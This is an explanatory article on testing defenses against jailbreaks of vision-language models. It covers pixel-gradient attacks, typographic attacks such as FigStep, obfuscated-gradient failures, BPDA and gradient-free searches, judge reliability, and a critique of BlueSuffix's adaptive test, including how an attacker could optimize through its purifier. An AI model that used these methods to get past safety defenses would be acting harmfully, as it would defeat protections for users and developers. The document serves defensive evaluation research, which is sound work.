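# Testing multimodal defenses that block gradients: semantic and search-based attacks

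## Pixel attacks, defenses that process the input, and what an adaptive test is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a text or image input that gets the model to comply anyway. Since 2023 researchers have proposed defenses that clean the image, inspect it, or replace it with a written description before the model answers. These defenses can look strong against attacks that compute small changes to pixels, but a test that uses only those attacks may miss easier ones, such as writing the request inside the image.

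*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that most of the open models share. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers. A smaller network, the projection, converts that list into "visual tokens", which have the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then processes these tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. In MiniGPT-4, an early open model that appears in much of this research, the builders left the encoder and the language model unchanged and trained only part of the connection between them. MiniGPT-4's refusals therefore come from a language model that had learned them from text.

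### How a pixel attack works

The model turns pixels into next-word probabilities entirely through smooth arithmetic, so anyone with its weights can compute how the probability of a given answer changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all requests for pancake recipes. The attacker picks a target text y, say the opening of a recipe, and defines a loss for the image x and the question q:

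L(x) = −log p(y | x, q)

The loss L is low when the model is likely to write the target. The gradient of L with respect to x has one entry for every pixel value, which shows whether to raise or lower that value to reduce the loss. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The total change is a pixel perturbation, and any attack that uses a derivative to improve its input in this way is a gradient-based attack.

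Most versions add a norm bound, a fixed maximum distance from an original image x₀. A common form is ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, which limits the largest change to any single value. With ε = 16/255, each color value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 16. After each step, the attack moves any value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used this method to make one image that works for many requests. Their loss summed −log p(yᵢ | x) over 66 derogatory sentences and included no request, so the optimization pushed the model toward hostile text in general. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and read the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage they counted as harmful.

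| Image | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Bound 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Bound 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Bound 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No bound | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The third column of figures shows a surprising result: the 66 sentences were insults, yet the image also made the model more willing to help with crimes. The first row is just as important, because it shows that MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the crime requests when given an ordinary picture. The attack therefore strengthened an existing tendency. The last column is weak evidence because its values move in steps of one thirtieth, which at ten answers per request suggests only three requests.

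### Why a jailbreaker can ignore the bound

The norm bound comes from research on image classifiers. If someone alters a photo of a cat and the classifier outputs "dog", that is an error only if the photo still shows a cat. Limiting the change to a small ε roughly guarantees that the true label stays the same.

Jailbreaks have no true label to preserve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the safety property depends on the input in classification but not in jailbreaking, where harmful output should never occur, whatever image comes with the request. Carlini and colleagues therefore started their own attack from random pixels. They noted that a malicious user has no need for stealth, and reported how much their images had changed only to show how small a change the attack required.

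The argument is older than vision-language models. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what they may submit. The strictest case allows only changes that a person could not detect. Looser cases require the attacker to preserve the content, make the input look unsuspicious, or include some particular thing. The loosest case allows any input. Gilmer and colleagues complained that most defense papers studied the strictest case without naming a real attacker who was limited to it. A user who wants a forbidden answer belongs to the loosest case, because they can upload anything.

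Distance does matter when a stranger plants a doctored photo that an honest user later passes to an assistant, because an odd-looking picture may raise suspicion. Bounded tests also have some value against jailbreaks, since failure within 16/255 is enough to show that a defense doesn't work. Holding up within the bound is much weaker evidence that it does, because ordinary images can lie far outside the bound. Black lettering on a white background, for example, changes pixel values by the entire range, well beyond even the 64/255 limit.

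### Cleaning, checking or captioning the image

Purification removes pixel perturbations from an image while keeping its visible content. Qi and colleagues tested a purifier called DiffPure, which adds random noise to mask the perturbation and then restores the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They measured how often MiniGPT-4 continued provocative text prompts with toxic language. The rate was 34.8% with a harmless image and 53.6% with an attack image at 16/255. The benefit of purification depended heavily on the amount of noise. A moderate amount lowered the rate to 37.5%, while less noise lowered it only to 49.8% and more noise only to 48.1%. Qi and colleagues had tuned their images against the model without the purifier, and they warned that a more careful attack might get past it.

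A detection defense leaves the image unchanged and decides whether the model should answer. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents one such defense, CIDER. It denoises a copy of the image and measures how closely the image matches the question before and after denoising. If the match drops by more than a set threshold, the system refuses.

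Caption conversion replaces the image with a text description before the model answers. This is meant to make refusals learned from text work again, since the whole input is now text.

Caption conversion is a non-differentiable component. A tiny change to a pixel either leaves the caption unchanged or flips a word, so there is no gradient to follow from the final answer back to the image. A detector's yes-or-no verdict is also non-differentiable. But both steps rely on smooth values that an attacker can use. The detector computes a score before it applies the threshold, and an attacker who knows this can add the score to the loss. The captioning model assigns a probability to each possible caption, and an attacker can adjust the pixels to make a chosen caption more likely.

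Diffusion purification leaves the gradient intact, because the denoiser is a neural network with derivatives like any other. Its random noise makes each gradient estimate different, and computing through many denoising passes takes a lot of memory and time. An attacker with enough of both can average the estimates over several runs. Mistaking this sort of obstacle for security is an old error, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) named in 2018.

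These defenses also let some content through by design. A good purifier preserves visible content, including a sentence written across the picture. A detector for tuned pixels may find none in a plain photograph of a sign. A good caption conveys what the picture means, which may put a forbidden request into words that the model's text-trained refusals can catch, or may pass along a scene that sounds innocent.

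### Adaptive, static, semantic and search-based attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. A static attack reuses inputs from earlier work without changing them for the defense under test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that evaluations of language-model defenses mostly rely on static sets or run a generic optimizer on a small budget without adapting it to the defense. As Athalye and colleagues said, a held-out set of attack examples that the defense's developers have not seen "is not an adaptive attack".

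Qi and colleagues give an indication of how much retuning an attack can matter, although their experiment changed the model rather than a defense. One version of LLaVA produced toxic text for 9.2% of prompts without an attack, 17.9% with an image tuned on MiniGPT-4, and 52.3% with an image tuned on LLaVA itself. Testing only the image tuned on MiniGPT-4 would have made LLaVA seem fairly robust.

Even a new attack may be weak. Carlini and colleagues showed this with text, where optimization is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. They built tasks for the small language model GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. The better of two published optimizers solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Since every task had a solution, the optimizer's failures were not evidence that no working input existed.

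A semantic attack works through the visible meaning of an image or text. A search-based attack tries inputs, observes the system's replies and revises them, without using gradients. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its output probabilities and attackers who see only the finished text. Even the last group can run a search-based attack.

"Non-gradient" and "semantic" describe different properties of an attack. The version of AttackVLM tested in *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) queries the target repeatedly and estimates from the replies which way to move the pixels. It uses no true gradient, but it changes only pixel values, so it is not semantic. FigStep is a typographic attack, which is a semantic attack that places the request in the image as readable text. It needs no loss, search or second attempt. Some attacks mix semantic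 content with pixel changes. Hades, also in that benchmark, combines written text, generated pictures that it refines over several rounds, and a pixel perturbation.

The two properties need separate tests. A gradient-free pixel search can show that a purifier has only made the gradient unusable, but not whether written requests pass through the purifier, because the search doesn't produce any. Adding a fixed set of typographic images tests for this, but the test is still static. To make it adaptive, the tester has to examine how the particular defense treats visible content and choose images accordingly.

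### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions, and these use different criteria. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. In many of the supposed successes, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English.

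For image attacks, the choice of judge can determine which kind seems more dangerous. On one LLaVA model, Weng and colleagues recorded success rates for FigStep of 84% with GPT-4 as judge and 50.5% with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They hypothesize that models often describe the harmful text in the picture without acting on it. GPT-4 counted the description as harmful, while the classifier required an answer to the request. The two judges mostly agreed on pixel attacks. As a result, Hades ranked first on average under GPT-4, and a pixel attack ranked first under the classifier.

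Some judges are also more accurate than others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. On a set of answers without open refusals, human labelers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes reported by the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark. The most accurate judge counted 3.9% of the failed attempts in that set as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse accuracy, with several judges close to chance against 6,642 human labels. However, its sample contained only hard cases, because one automatic judge had already flagged every answer as harmful. A judge's errors can also differ from system to system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which one judge understates the success rate for one system, at 46%, and overstates it for another, at 60%. A defense that changes the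 style of a model's answers could produce such a gap by itself.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues note that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, even if the attack doesn't improve.

A success rate should also be compared with a baseline. The requests in Weng and colleagues' benchmark succeeded 22.6% of the time as plain text and 39.9% of the time with a blank image attached, averaged over six models and scored by the HarmBench classifier. Only one of the eight attack configurations did better than the blank image on that measure. Low rates can also mislead, because a model may fail to follow a request without refusing it. InstructBLIP resisted FigStep largely because it repeated the words in the picture,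 and MiniGPT-4 because it treated the prompt as a request to draw something. If a purifier blurs the lettering in an image, the rate may fall for the same reason, and it could rise again with a model that reads better.

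## Nine image-classifier defenses from 2018: when a failed gradient is mistaken for robustness

Image-classifier researchers met this problem years before anyone tried to jailbreak a vision-language model. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses against pixel perturbations from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, one with full access to the network, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker, but images that fooled the classifier still existed within the allowed distance from the original image. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

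The table gives the share of images that each classifier still labeled correctly under attack. A dash means Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable figure from the original paper. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, ImageNet larger photographs in a thousand classes, and MNIST handwritten digits.

| Defense | What it does | Images | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
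| Thermometer encoding | Writes each brightness as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images with unusual neighbors | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
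| PixelDefend | Moves pixels toward more typical values | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Redraws the digit with an image generator | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attacked images from an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Most rows allow each pixel value to change by up to about 8/255. The limit for cascade adversarial training is half that, while the limits for input transformations and Defense-GAN apply to the average change across the image.

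The last two rows are the defenses whose reported accuracy, though modest, held up. Both attack the network during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked images, which leaves the gradient usable. Thermometer encoding shows that an obfuscated gradient can make a network less robust. Its designers also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone, probably because the network had trained against an attack that didn't work properly.

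### Three ways to lose a gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation whose output jumps. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels turns brightness values of 0.66 and 0.67 into the same code, 1111110000. The code changes only at the jumps between levels, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the defense draws random numbers, as diffusion purification does. The designers of random resizing had called an attack over many sizes and positions "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by averaging the gradient over random draws, a method called expectation over transformation, and reduced its accuracy to zero.

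Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop, because the loop's derivative is a product of many factors and can shrink toward zero or grow very large. Defense-GAN has such a loop. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, the defense searches step by step for the z whose picture is closest to x, then classifies that picture.

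Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching over z themselves, and they always found a picture that resembled x and fooled the classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would have misclassified them. The real version searched imperfectly and shifted the pictures slightly, which was enough to spoil the attack, so the defense owed some of its resistance to its own inaccuracy. A second attack, aimed at the real procedure, succeeded on 45% of images, which is the partial break in the table.

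### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a broken gradient:

- One large gradient step works better than many small steps.
- Attackers without access to the weights do better than attackers with it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy in its white-box test, but only 67% against images tuned on a different network.
- An attack with no distance limit still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
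- Random sampling within the bound finds misclassified images where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger bound doesn't produce more successes.

Each of the five signs is evidence that the attack is weak, but their absence doesn't show that the attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues said that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound.

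Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample to the checklist in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defense, Parametric Noise Injection, adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network, and its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with perturbations of up to 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network slightly less robust. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that even this may miss some cases.

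### Running the defense forward and skipping it backward

Many of the defenses put a cleaning step g in front of a classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

J(x), the table of derivatives of g, records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. JPEG compression rounds its values, so almost every entry in J is zero, and the product is zero too. The classifier's own gradient, ∇f(z), is still usable.

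Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, replaces the useless factor. A cleaning step should return nearly the same picture, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker therefore treats g as the identity function when computing derivatives, which makes J the identity matrix:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to adjust the uncleaned image. The attacker then repeats these steps.

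A function can be close to the identity and still have a derivative far from one. Suppose a defense rounds each brightness to the nearest multiple of 8. A rise from 97 to 98 doesn't change the output, so the derivative there is zero, but a rise from 97 to 177 raises the output by 80. The average slope is one. BPDA uses this average slope in place of the derivative, which makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, but the errors are small enough that the attack succeeds over many steps. With this method Athalye and colleagues defeated JPEG compression and cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

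Where a step of the defense is far from the identity function, the attacker can approximate it with a smooth function. This substitute should replace the step only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely because it was optimizing against the substitute instead of the actual defense.

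### Why the shortcut fails for captions

A captioner takes in an image, perhaps 150,000 numbers, and returns a short list of words. The approximation g(x) ≈ x therefore cannot hold, and there is no identity matrix between pixels and words.

The identity does fit at one point inside the captioner. At each position t, the captioner computes a list of probabilities pₜ over its vocabulary and picks the likeliest word. The choice can take the form of a list yₜ of the same length, with a one for the chosen word and zeros elsewhere. *TokenChain* (2025), a system that links speech recognition to speech synthesis, treats the step from pₜ to yₜ as the identity in order to train the recognizer on errors made further down the chain. An attacker with the captioner's weights could borrow the step to adjust pixels:

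∂L/∂x ≈ Σₜ (∂L/∂yₜ)(∂pₜ/∂x)

This gives a gradient, but probably a poor one. The list yₜ is close to pₜ only when the captioner assigns nearly all the probability to one word, and then the probabilities barely respond to the pixels, so the second factor is close to zero. When the probability is spread over several words, the second factor is larger, but yₜ is a poor approximation of pₜ. The staircase argument doesn't help, because there are no values halfway between two words. Changing a word also alters the probabilities of every word after it.

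Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that BPDA suits only functions that are already "almost differentiable". Denoisers and compressors usually qualify, but captioners don't.

A tester may then fall back on images tuned against the undefended model, but if those images fail, that is only weak evidence of robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) examined a denoiser that had won a competition against more than 100 attackers who didn't know about it. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against images tuned on the bare classifier, but accuracy fell to 0% once the attack also computed gradients through the denoiser. Computing those gradients was easy because the denoiser was an ordinary neural network. A captioner can't be checked as easily, so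 a misleading result like the 75% could go unchallenged.

### Searching the pixels without a gradient

An attacker can do without a usable gradient. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's final label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It then takes a small random step followed by a small step toward the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Over many rounds, the image becomes almost identical to the photograph.

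Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, an older defense that had cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Distillation pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient vanishes. It doesn't affect the final label, and the Boundary Attack still succeeded. On MNIST, the attack needed changes of about the same size as for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the squared distance roughly doubled but remained tiny. The attack was slow, though. On one ImageNet network, it ran the classifier about 1.2 million times per image, while a fast gradient-based attack needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

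Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which sees the classifier's output scores and estimates a slope from them. It picks a random list v of plus and minus ones, moves all the pixels a small distance δ along v and then against it, and compares the losses:

slope estimate = v · [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ

The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step and moves the image back inside the bound. Because δ is a finite distance, the comparison can span a flat step in the function, where the derivative is zero. JPEG compression had kept 15% accuracy against images tuned on the undefended network, and SPSA reduced that to 0%. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% to about 10%.

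Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network, where they expected no hidden weakness, and found almost none. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under the gradient-based attack, and SPSA succeeded and the gradient-based attack failed on only 0.2% of images. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case error and the error that the attack finds. Nobody can compute the true error, but a second attack of a different kind gives a lower bound on the gap.

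Randomness weakens these searches, because a single noisy reply may point the wrong way. For most of their tests in *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) therefore trained a copy of each defended classifier on the labels it returned, then tuned images on the copy. Seven of nine recent defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points. If a defense adds noise, its resistance to the Boundary Attack or SPSA is weak evidence of robustness.

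### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that nearly all defense papers followed the advice to test against adaptive attacks by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, ten of which had come with adaptive tests, and reduced the performance of each to well below what had been claimed.

The mistakes varied. One defense trained several networks to disagree with each other. Its paper reported 48% accuracy, but the attacks had run for only ten steps. Larger steps lowered accuracy to 26%, and running 250 of them lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of search lowered it to zero. Another defense combined networks through an error-correcting code, and its paper reported 57% accuracy. The paper also reported nearly 40% when every pixel could move by half the full range.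 Changes that large can turn any picture into the same flat gray, so no classifier could be that accurate. The false result came from an unstable chain of logarithms in the code. Removing the logarithms and making a few standard improvements to the attack lowered accuracy to below 5%.

A third defense, k-Winners Take All, deliberately broke the gradient by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient from 20,000 random points around each image and reduced its accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

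BPDA could also make a defense look more robust than it was. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in again, and its designers had attacked it using BPDA, treating this cleaning step as the identity. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' result of 35% accuracy, then lowered it to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions. They also found that the cleaning step was not close to the identity, because the reconstructed picture still looked much like the version with missing pixels. Correcting for this did not improve the attack, however, and the classifier behind the cleaning step was somewhat robust by itself.

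No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to block it. Reusing the attack that broke the last defense is therefore only a sanity check. Nasr and colleagues made the same point about language models in 2025.

They chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the count isn't a failure rate for the field. Some defenses also kept part of their accuracy. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues argue that some image cleaning helps for reasons other than a masked gradient. They attacked compression defenses using real gradients, the identity shortcut and a trained imitation of the compressor. At 8/255, the classifier kept 8.6% accuracy when one compressor produced plain reconstructions and 21.2% when it filled in realistic detail. At 16/255, accuracy with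 realistic detail was only 8%. Their attacks ran for ten steps by default, so the remaining advantage may shrink under a longer attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also held that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but later results count against this claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published defenses. The best agent succeeded 21% of the time on real research code. A year later, in *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A small budget for expert labor is becoming harder to accept as a reason for weak testing.

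### What a search near the original image leaves out

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to search only within a fixed distance of the original image, which rules out black lettering on a white background. The Boundary Attack does include distant images, but it starts from one that already works and then moves closer to the original. A jailbreaker doesn't need to be close to the original, and would still have to find the starting image some other way.

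Results for diffusion purifiers can depend heavily on the limit placed on the size of an attack's changes, even when the attack still alters pixels. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that early tests overestimated these purifiers and that later tests with full gradients put their accuracy near 46%. An attack called DiffBreak replaces the usual norm bound with a measure of visual similarity, which keeps the picture looking natural while the attack makes broad, smooth changes. In *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The test used only 64 images per trial, but a result of zero leaves little room for sampling error. The altered pictures still show the same objects, so DiffBreak is far from a semantic attack.

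Athalye and colleagues deliberately kept their attacks within the limits set in each defense's paper. They wrote that a classifier is often easy to fool by exceeding those limits, but that only an attack within them shows the paper's claim was wrong. Semantic attacks on vision-language models aren't confined to such limits. If a sentence written across a picture gets past a purifier, that refutes a claim that the purifier stops jailbreaks, but not a claim about changes of up to 16/255.

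## BlueSuffix: cleaning the image and rewriting the text

An image purifier doesn't change the user's typed question, so a jailbreak in the text still reaches the model. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng et al., 2024) therefore combines a purifier with two steps that change the text. All three steps run before the vision-language model and need no access to its weights, so an operator can also use them with a commercial model.

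### The three parts

The first part is DiffPure, the diffusion purifier that Qi and colleagues also tested. It adds noise to the image in S small steps:

x_s = √α_s · x_{s−1} + √(1 − α_s) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

Here x₀ is the uploaded image and ε is fresh random noise for every pixel value. The number α_s is slightly below one and sets how much of the picture each step keeps. A denoising network f_θ then works backward from the noisy image:

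x̂_{s−1} = f_θ(x̂_s, s), starting from x̂_S = x_S

The vision-language model receives the final result, x̂₀.

The noising steps are equivalent to a single step, x_S = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where ᾱ is the product of all the α_s. If ᾱ is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A perturbation at the 16/255 limit shifts a value by about 0.11, a quarter of that, so the noise mostly hides it. Black and white differ by about 1.8, four times the noise, so large black letters on a white background stay visible. But the noise is independent at each pixel, so it averages out over an area. A perturbation that shifts a whole region in the same direction can therefore survive better than one that varies from pixel to pixel.

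The second part is a language model, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that rewrites the typed question. Zhao and colleagues describe this as adding detail without changing the meaning, but they also instruct the rewriter to first decide whether the question may hide a safety or ethical risk. If it finds none, it returns the question unchanged. Otherwise it rewrites the question so that another model will recognize the risk more easily and refuse. In effect, GPT-4o acts as a harm detector and passes a warning to the weaker model in the rewritten question.

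The third part is a suffix generator, a copy of the small language model GPT-2 that appends a short text to the rewritten question. Zhao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to maximize the average of

R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward R(y) is 1 if GPT-4o judges the protected model's answer y to be harmless, and 0 otherwise. D_KL measures how far the generator π has moved from the original GPT-2, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty helps stop the generator from producing the same few suffixes every time.

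Neither text component receives the image. The image influences the suffix generator only during training, through the protected model's answers. If the typed question is harmless and the forbidden request is in the image, the rewriter has nothing harmful to change, and the suffix generator receives only a harmless question.

### Zero successes for four attacks

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment includes five attacks on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model:

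- VAA is Qi and colleagues' universal image, tuned on derogatory sentences.
- ImgJP tunes an image so that the model starts its answer by agreeing.
- GCG uses gradients to choose a string of text that the attacker adds to the request.
- AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- BAP combines a universal pixel perturbation with a request that ChatGPT has reworded.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, with GPT-4o as judge. The safety prompt is an optimized instruction that accompanies the user's question.

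| Attack | Changes | No defense | DiffPure | Safety prompt | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | Image | 57.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 0 |
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 19.0 | 0 |
| GCG | Text | 60.0 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0 | 80.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| BAP | Both | 61.02 | 32.47 | 28.36 | 11.84 | 4.65 |

DiffPure weakened both image attacks but barely affected the text attacks. The 42.5% for VAA probably understates how well it removed the perturbation, because LLaVA answers some harmful requests regardless of the image. The same model complied with 33.8% of the 2,000 harmful requests in RedTeam-2K, a separate dataset, when they were given as plain text with a harmless image. Zhao and colleagues give no such baseline for the VAA requests, so it is unclear how much of the 42.5% the perturbation caused.

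The text components appear to provide most of BlueSuffix's protection. Even against ImgJP, which changes only the image, a safety prompt worked better than DiffPure. When Zhao and colleagues removed one component at a time, the rewriter did better with the suffix generator than with the purifier. They also found that the rewriter without the suffix generator sometimes produced a stronger jailbreak than the original prompt.

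The zero success rates come from small samples, with 40 requests for VAA and 100 for each of the other three attacks. Zero successes in 100 tries are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, and zero in 40 with about 7%. All four attacks were also static, because they were designed for models without this defense.

The BAP result has different problems. Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator on BAP prompts covering all 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench, the benchmark that also supplied the test requests. GPT-4o gave the rewards in training and then judged the test, so the generator may have learned to produce suffixes that GPT-4o in particular scores well. BlueSuffix also cut BAP's success rate on LLaVA from 80.2% to 7.05% on RedTeam-2K, which wasn't used in training, and this addresses the concern about overlapping topics. But GPT-4o judged that test too, so the concern about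 the judge remains.

### Running BAP again on the cleaned prompts

For their adaptive test, Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every component, including the trained suffix generator. They applied BAP to images and texts that BlueSuffix had already processed, then sent the new versions through BlueSuffix again. The attack's average success rate on LLaVA rose from 4.65% to 5.64%. The rate for illegal activity rose from 6.19% to 9.28%, while the rate for hate speech fell from 7.36% to 6.13%.

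The test shows that a second round of BAP recovers very little of the success rate it lost to the defense. But BAP was a poor choice for an adaptive attack, because it no longer helped the attacker. On RedTeam-2K with BlueSuffix in place, BAP succeeded 7.05% of the time on LLaVA, while the plain request with a harmless image succeeded 8.0% of the time. The plain request also did slightly better on the two other open models, so an attacker would have gained more by dropping BAP than by repeating it.

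An attacker can also know the components without optimizing against them. In describing the test, Zhao and colleagues don't mention computing gradients through the denoiser or averaging over its random noise, and they didn't tune the image to make LLaVA comply with the rewritten question and its suffix.

Such an attack is possible in principle. The rewriter and the suffix generator are not differentiable, but the image doesn't pass through either of them. A tester with the model's weights can run both on the request, hold the resulting text fixed, and compute the gradient from the model's answer back through the denoiser to the pixels. As with other randomized defenses, the tester would average over several runs, and could use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation if the full gradient takes too much memory.

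Zhao and colleagues didn't adapt the text attacks either. They could have rerun AutoDAN with the rewriter in the loop, or had a language model reword the request after each refusal. They also tested no semantic attacks through the image. The appendices describe six kinds of input, counting the plain request. None is typographic, although the introduction cites FigStep, and none uses visual role-play or harmless-looking composites.

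### A rival team's test

*Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) includes some of these attacks and compares its own defense with BlueSuffix. To save computation, Lu, Pang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as BlueSuffix's rewriter. That choice should matter little, since Zhao and colleagues measured a 4.98% success rate for BAP on LLaVA with the Llama rewriter and 4.65% with GPT-4o.

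The attacks came from JailBreakV-28K, a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Three of the five kinds use text that earlier researchers wrote for text-only language models. The other two use images. One is FigStep, and the other is a query-relevant attack with pictures related to the request. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, first without a defense and then with BlueSuffix.

| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Bunny-v1.0-4B | mPLUG-Owl2 |
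|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (text) | 64 → 21 | 23 → 11 | 59 → 20 |
| Persuasion (text) | 25 → 5 | 7 → 3 | 26 → 6 |
| Template (text) | 69 → 65 | 46 → 41 | 69 → 65 |
| FigStep (image) | 36 → 6 | 42 → 8 | 32 → 16 |
| Query-relevant (image) | 32 → 4 | 15 → 3 | 31 → 6 |

The results in the FigStep row are unexpected because the defense's text components never receive the image. The suffix may make the model more cautious even when the typed question is harmless. Or DiffPure may have blurred the lettering, in which case larger letters might restore the attack. Lu and colleagues didn't test the components separately or adapt the FigStep images to get past the defense. Still, the results suggest that typographic attacks don't automatically get past a purifier.

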